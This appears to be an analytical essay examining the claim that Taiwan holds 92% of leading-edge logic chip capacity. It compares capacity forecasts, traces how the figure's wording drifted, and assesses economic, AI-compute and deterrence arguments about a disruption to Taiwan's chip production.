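The 2% for mainland China also looks too low. If world capacity reached a million 12-inch wafers a month by 2032, about six times the rough total for 2019, then 2% would be 20,000 a month. Most outside estimates already put SMIC above that in 2025, though SMIC doesn't publish the number. Its yields are reportedly poor because export controls keep it from buying the best lithography machines, but poor yields don't reduce installed capacity.

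These changes raise the US and Chinese shares and lower Europe's. Their effect on Taiwan's share is unclear, because TSMC has also expanded its plans at home.

### Rival projections

TrendForce has revised its forecasts for advanced foundry capacity several times. The first forecast below comes from Semiconductor Digest and the second from TrendForce. In the March 2025 forecast, Taiwan's share comes from I-Connect007's *U.S. to Hold Over 20% of Advanced Semiconductor Capacity by 2030* and the US share from TrendForce's *TSMC Expands US Investment to US$165 Billion* (2025). SemiMedia reported the latest forecast.

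| Date of forecast | Year it refers to | Taiwan | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 2027 | 60% | 17% |
| May 2024 | 2027 | 55% | 22% |
| March 2025 | 2030 | 58% | 22% |
| December 2025 | 2030 | 55% | 28% |

In May 2024, TrendForce expected the US share to reach 22% in 2027. Ten months later it had pushed that date back to 2030, even though TSMC had just added $100 billion to its Arizona plans. It then raised the 2030 figure by six points, to 28%. Forecasts that change this much in under two years are a weak basis for policy, and even the latest one predates TSMC's July 2026 announcement. The 28% matches the SIA and BCG forecast for 2032, but the two forecasts cover different nodes and kinds of fab.

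IDC (2024), in a forecast on Intel's website, expected the US to have 19% of leading-edge capacity by 2030, the EU 11% and Japan 9%. It defined the leading edge as 5nm, moving to 3nm and below. The EU figure is hard to defend now that Intel has dropped its plan for a fab in Magdeburg.

President Trump told Fox Business that the US could have "50 per cent of the chip market" by the end of his term, ANI's *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026) reports. The US has already passed that level if "chip market" means sales, since American companies had 53.4% of the world total in 2025, according to LaRocca. No published forecast has the US reaching 50% of manufacturing capacity by January 2029, when his term ends. Only two of TSMC's Arizona fabs are certain to be in volume production by then, according to the company's schedule.

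Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied in early July 2026 that TSMC had announced 16 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, and that the US would never build as many. Two weeks later TSMC raised its American total to 12 facilities, so the gap in announced plants is smaller than Kung implied. But his count left out TSMC's existing plants, most of which are in Taiwan.

The City of Phoenix says that about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2nm and better will be in Arizona once all the announced fabs are complete. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, gave the same figure in April 2025, when the plan was for six fabs. Either the city repeated an old number or TSMC's plans for Taiwan have grown about as fast as those for Arizona. Either way, Taiwan would keep the larger share of TSMC's most advanced capacity.

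### Keeping the newest process at home

After TSMC announced the extra $100 billion, Taiwan's government said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). In late 2025, officials described the working rule as "N minus 2", meaning TSMC's fabs abroad should be two generations behind its newest process. The government has leverage because TSMC needs its approval for large investments abroad.

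TSMC's Arizona fabs have so far been years behind its fabs in Taiwan. TSMC began volume production at 3nm in Taiwan at the end of 2022 and plans to do so in Arizona in the second half of 2027, almost five years later. It started 2nm production in Taiwan in late 2025 and is targeting the end of the decade for its 2nm fab in Arizona. Its next major process, A14, should enter production in 2028. TSMC intends to bring A14 to Arizona, and the American chip designer AMD plans to use it there, but neither has given a date.

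The gap is harder to measure in generations. When Arizona starts making 3nm chips, Taiwan's newest process will be A16, which comes after 2nm. Arizona will be two generations behind if A16 counts as a new generation, or one if it counts as an improved version of 2nm.

Because of this lag, Taiwan can lose share below 10nm while keeping nearly all of TSMC's newest production. The category now includes everything from 7nm to 2nm, so a 4nm wafer from Arizona counts as much as a 2nm wafer from Taiwan.

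Taiwan isn't the only place that makes 2nm-class chips. Intel and Samsung both brought 2nm-class products to market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), which forecast TSMC's first for the third quarter. Intel released Panther Lake, a laptop processor whose main computing part is made in Arizona, and Samsung released the Exynos 2600, a phone processor made in South Korea. The US therefore had a 2nm-class process in production years before TSMC will bring its own there. Taiwan's rule can't prevent this because it applies only to Taiwanese companies.

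Being first to market does not show how much a company can produce. TSMC plans to make 90,000 2nm wafers a month at the end of 2026, enough to fill more than two and a half standard fabs. Intel and Samsung launched their processes with their own chips, whereas TSMC makes 2nm chips for other companies. Taiwan's near-monopoly on the newest node is therefore mainly in high-volume contract manufacturing, and companies without fabs, such as Apple, AMD and Nvidia, depend on it most.

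## Do the arguments about Taiwan and AI compute follow from the figure?

Taiwan's fabs matter a great deal to AI, but the 92% figure is weak evidence for that. Most of the AI accelerators in use in 2019 came from Taiwan but fell outside the sub-10nm category that SIA and BCG measured. The estimate of $490 billion in lost sales for device makers, which often appears beside the figure, covers all of Taiwan's foundries, including those that make old and cheap chips.

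### How the wording changed

SIA gave the figure to the US Commerce Department on 5 April 2021, in comments for a supply chain review that President Biden had ordered in February. The comments correctly described the figure as capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometers in Taiwan, except for the word "currently".

The Commerce Department then wrote the chapter on chips in the review, which the White House released in June. In the Taipei Times (2021), Thomas Shattuck, a researcher at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, quoted the department's version of the figure, that the world economy relies on Taiwanese firms for 92% of "leading-edge semiconductor production". This version replaces capacity with production, fabs in Taiwan with Taiwanese firms, and everything below 10nm with the leading edge, and it doesn't give a year.

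Treating Taiwan's share of capacity as the share held by Taiwanese firms caused no problem in 2021, but it matters now that TSMC makes 4nm chips in Arizona. A blockade of Taiwan would not stop that production, but a share counted by company still includes it in the Taiwanese total. Such a share therefore can't show whether the new American fabs have reduced the risk.

The White House (2021) used the review to ask Congress for at least $50 billion for chip manufacturing and research, the programme size that SIA and BCG had modelled. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The 92% figure was only part of the case for the funding. Car factories were also closing in 2021 for lack of chips, mostly old and cheap ones that the figure doesn't cover.

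Later writers loosened the wording further. In May 2023 the Ohio Manufacturers' Association credited Taiwan with "92% of the world's production", rather than capacity, of logic chips with components smaller than 10 nanometers. It also treated the node's name as a measurement of component size. In the introduction to *Silicon Triangle*, a Hoover Institution report, Schell, Diamond and Ellis wrote that TSMC "alone makes more than 90 percent" of the world's leading-edge chips. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, dated the 92% to "two years ago" in an article that included figures for 2024.

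On 4 December 2026, President Trump said that TSMC makes "almost 100% of the chips in the world". News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world's chips* (2026) compares this claim with companies' shipments. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15 million 12-inch wafers in 2025, while GlobalFoundries, a much smaller foundry, shipped 2.3 million, and companies such as Micron make their own memory chips. TSMC owned only about 13% of the world's wafer capacity at the end of 2021. Trump may have had in mind the Commerce Department's April 2024 statement that TSMC made more than 90% of the most advanced logic chips, but his claim about all chips is far from true.

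### What a stoppage would cost

The economic argument about Taiwan has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Taiwan makes a large share of the chips that other industries need.
2. A war, a blockade or an earthquake could stop its fabs.
3. Other countries couldn't replace those fabs for years.
4. A stoppage would therefore do great damage, and governments should pay to reduce the dependence.

The best-known numbers come from the 2021 report, in a scenario that Varas and colleagues call extreme and hypothetical. They estimate that if all of Taiwan's foundries stopped for a year, the foundries would lose $42 billion in revenue and makers of electronic devices would lose $490 billion, about twelve times as much. If the stoppage were permanent, building replacement capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion.

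None of these amounts depends on the 92%. BCG calculated the device makers' loss from the share of computers, servers, smartphones, car electronics and industrial cameras that use chips from Taiwanese fabs, at any node. TSMC's 7nm process brought in about 27% of its wafer revenue in 2019, and no other Taiwanese foundry made chips below 10nm, so most of the $42 billion came from older technology. A phone needs many cheaper chips as well as an advanced processor, and a manufacturer can't ship it if the cheaper ones are missing.

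The $490 billion estimate could be too high or too low. It seems to count every device held up for lack of a Taiwanese chip as a lost sale, although some buyers would wait and some companies hold stocks of chips. It also leaves out losses beyond device makers' revenue, such as those of offices and factories that would go without equipment.

Later estimates are much higher, partly because they cover more. Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion in January 2024, or 10% of world output, but that includes the effects of the fighting, sanctions and falling markets as well as the loss of chips. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that industries using chips directly account for 5.3% of world output, or almost $6 trillion, though a shortage would eliminate only part of that. The same article puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62% and still predicts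 a very large shock, so the economic argument would hold even if Taiwan's share were much lower than 92%.

Its conclusion about subsidies is weaker. The $50 billion programme was a seventh of what SIA and BCG thought it would cost to replace Taiwan's foundries. It could pay for the few advanced fabs they wanted for defense and critical infrastructure, so the argument holds up fairly well for that purpose. But the programme couldn't protect the wider economy if Taiwan's foundries stopped production.

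*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), a study from the research organisation RAND, recommends that the US respond with its allies rather than alone. That seems sensible because much of the remaining capacity is in allied countries.

### The argument about AI compute

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on advanced AI and national security, describes Taiwan as the sole source of high-end AI chips. It warns that a Chinese invasion would damage AI in the West much more than in China. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecasting essay, cites the 92% directly. It argues that an invasion would delay AI capable of transforming the economy by years, unless companies had already built enough hardware. The reasoning in such texts is roughly this:

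1. Progress in AI depends on a growing stock of accelerators.
2. Accelerators need the newest logic processes.
3. Nearly all of that logic comes from Taiwan.
4. A war or blockade would cut off the supply.
5. The growth of AI compute would therefore slow sharply.

Good evidence supports the idea that chips limit growth. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said on an earnings call that a lack of chips, not power, was holding back AI data centers, according to Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business. Wei has a commercial interest in this claim because TSMC sells the chips, but he also knows about the orders it can't fill.

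The link between AI and the newest logic chips is more recent than the 92% figure. This table lists the process TSMC used for some of the main AI accelerators.

| Accelerator | Introduced | TSMC process | Below 10nm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 12nm | No |
| Google TPU v3 | 2018 | 16nm | No |
| Cerebras WSE | 2019 | 16nm | No |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 7nm | Yes |
| Google TPU v4 | 2021 | 7nm | Yes |
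| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 4nm class | Yes |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2024 | 4nm class | Yes |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 3nm class | Yes |

The V100 was the standard chip for training AI models in 2019, and Google trained its models on TPUs. Both belonged in SIA and BCG's 10–22nm group, where Taiwan had 28% of capacity and the US had 43%. A few accelerators used 7nm in 2019, including Huawei's Ascend 910 and AMD's MI50, but they had a small share of the market. Phone processors used much of the sub-10nm capacity.

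*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* lists nine accelerators to show TSMC's importance. Five of them (the V100, the first three TPUs and the first Cerebras chip) used nodes above 10nm. The list is better evidence than the 92% figure in the same passage, because it shows who made the chips that AI companies were using. Taiwan's share of capacity at the V100's node was 28%, yet Nvidia did not have plenty of alternatives to TSMC.

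Today's AI accelerators use sub-10nm processes, and most still come from TSMC. Nvidia's Rubin uses a 3nm process, which TSMC runs only in Taiwan as of 2026. TSMC also runs Blackwell's 4nm-class process in Arizona, where it and Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer in October 2025. Google, AMD, Amazon and Microsoft also rely on TSMC for their main accelerators. The exceptions are Huawei, which now uses SMIC in mainland China, and Tesla, which has ordered AI chips from Samsung.

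"Sole source" is therefore close to the truth for high-end accelerators outside China, but that is a claim about how much TSMC's customers rely on it, which can't be inferred from Taiwan's share of capacity. By SIA and BCG's count, South Korea's share of sub-10nm capacity rose from 8% to 31% between 2019 and 2022, yet Nvidia's data-center chips still came from TSMC. Samsung is capable of such work, and made Nvidia's gaming processors on its 8nm process from 2020. But moving a finished design to another foundry means redoing much of the engineering, so Samsung's capacity would help little in the first year of a crisis.

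Even a complete cutoff would leave existing accelerators running outside Taiwan. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute would normally grow by a factor of *g* in a year, and Taiwan supplies a share *s* of the new chips. If that supply stops for the whole year, then, ignoring chips that wear out:

Shortfall at the end of the year = *s* × (*g* − 1) ÷ *g*

If the world's stock of AI compute would have doubled over the year and Taiwan supplies 90% of new accelerators, a cutoff leaves the world with 45% less compute than expected at the end of the year. If the stock would have tripled, the shortfall is 60%. In both cases, the world still has slightly more compute than before the war. These growth rates are assumptions, but the shortfall is larger when AI compute is growing faster. If Taiwan's share is 69% instead of 92%, the shortfall in the doubling case drops from 46% to 35%, which is still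 severe.

Taiwan's share alone can't settle who would lose most from a war, because that also depends on how many accelerators each side already has and how fast SMIC can expand. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that China could gain a decisive advantage, because it has invested heavily in chipmaking at home while the West would lose its supply. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on an internet forum, agrees that a war would disrupt Chinese chipmaking less. But its author doubts that China could run TSMC's fabs without the staff's cooperation, and notes that Chinese chips aren't yet very competitive. If China still relied on foreign chips when war broke out, the US might keep its lead.

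### Packaging, memory and lithography

A fab's chips can't become a finished accelerator without advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory in one unit. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips in Taiwan, using a method called CoWoS. Blackwell wafers made in Arizona have had to be shipped to Taiwan for it. An Arizona wafer still lowers Taiwan's share in a count like SIA and BCG's, even if its chips can't be used until a plant in Taiwan packages them.

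In its 2021 comments, SIA warned that the US had no large-scale commercial plant for the most advanced packaging. Intel opened one in New Mexico in January 2024, but a chip designed for CoWoS can't simply move there. Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground on an Arizona plant in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. TSMC's finished Arizona campus will include advanced packaging, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026), but TSMC had no packaging plant running there by December 2026. Until these plants open, the Arizona fab offers AI companies less protection than its wafer capacity suggests.

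AI compute also depends on other countries, which makes Taiwan less exceptional. Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names SK hynix, Samsung and Micron as the three major suppliers. The first two are South Korean, so a war in Korea could stop the production of accelerators even if every fab in Taiwan kept working. The 92% figure covers only logic chips, so it leaves out this dependency.

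Lithography machines, which print the circuits on the wafer, are an even narrower bottleneck than Taiwan's fabs. Varas and colleagues put the Dutch company ASML's share of the market for the extreme ultraviolet machines that the newest nodes require at practically 100%. A stoppage at TSMC would cut the supply of new accelerators within months, but a stoppage at ASML would take longer to have an effect because fabs could keep using the machines they have. They would still need spare parts, though, and couldn't expand much.

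Taiwan and South Korea also share some risks, which makes South Korea a poor backup for Taiwan. Each gets around 30–40% of its electricity from gas. When war closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the closure disrupted 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%, according to the research group Epoch AI.

### Does concentration deter an attack?

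Some analysts think Taiwan's chip industry protects it, a theory they call the "silicon shield". According to Microwave Journal, the shield deters China because a war would wreck digital infrastructure worldwide, including China's own. Another version of the theory concerns the US. *All-In on AI* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that Taiwan's chips give the US a strong interest in the island's security, and that the AI race strengthens this interest. A separate Stimson commentary says the shield makes an attack substantially riskier but doesn't make Taiwan invincible.

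The opposing view is that concentration makes Taiwan a more attractive target. If an invasion would deprive the West of AI chips and hurt China much less, as *Superintelligence Strategy* claims, then a Chinese government worried about losing the AI race has one more reason to attack, even if it couldn't capture a working fab. American export controls strengthen this motive, because a country that can't buy the best chips loses less when production stops.

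Some also doubt that the US would, or should, fight for chips. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, argues that a war between great powers would harm the US far more than losing Taiwan's chips would. It wants Washington to ease tensions with Beijing, partly to gain time to find other suppliers. Many people in Taiwan fear what would happen if the US found them. The Stimson Center reports that some prominent Americans openly say the island's fate won't matter once enough production has moved to the US. It says such talk helps pro-Beijing politicians.

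The 92% figure indicates that in 2019 other countries had almost no alternative to Taiwan for one class of chip. That makes it plausible that a war would do great harm, which neither side disputes. They disagree about whether China would suffer more than its rivals and whether its leaders would care, and a share of wafer capacity is no evidence on either point. Nor does the figure settle whether fabs should move abroad, which would weaken Taiwan's protection if its chip industry deters an attack but make Taiwan safer if the concentration invites one.

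The figure also doesn't indicate how likely a war is. For that, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* uses the 44 years without open conflict since 1979 and a share price of about 13 times annual earnings. That price could fit an invasion that was certain to happen in 13 years, or a 50% chance of invasion if the shares would otherwise trade at 26 times earnings. It rules out only an invasion that is both very likely and very soon.
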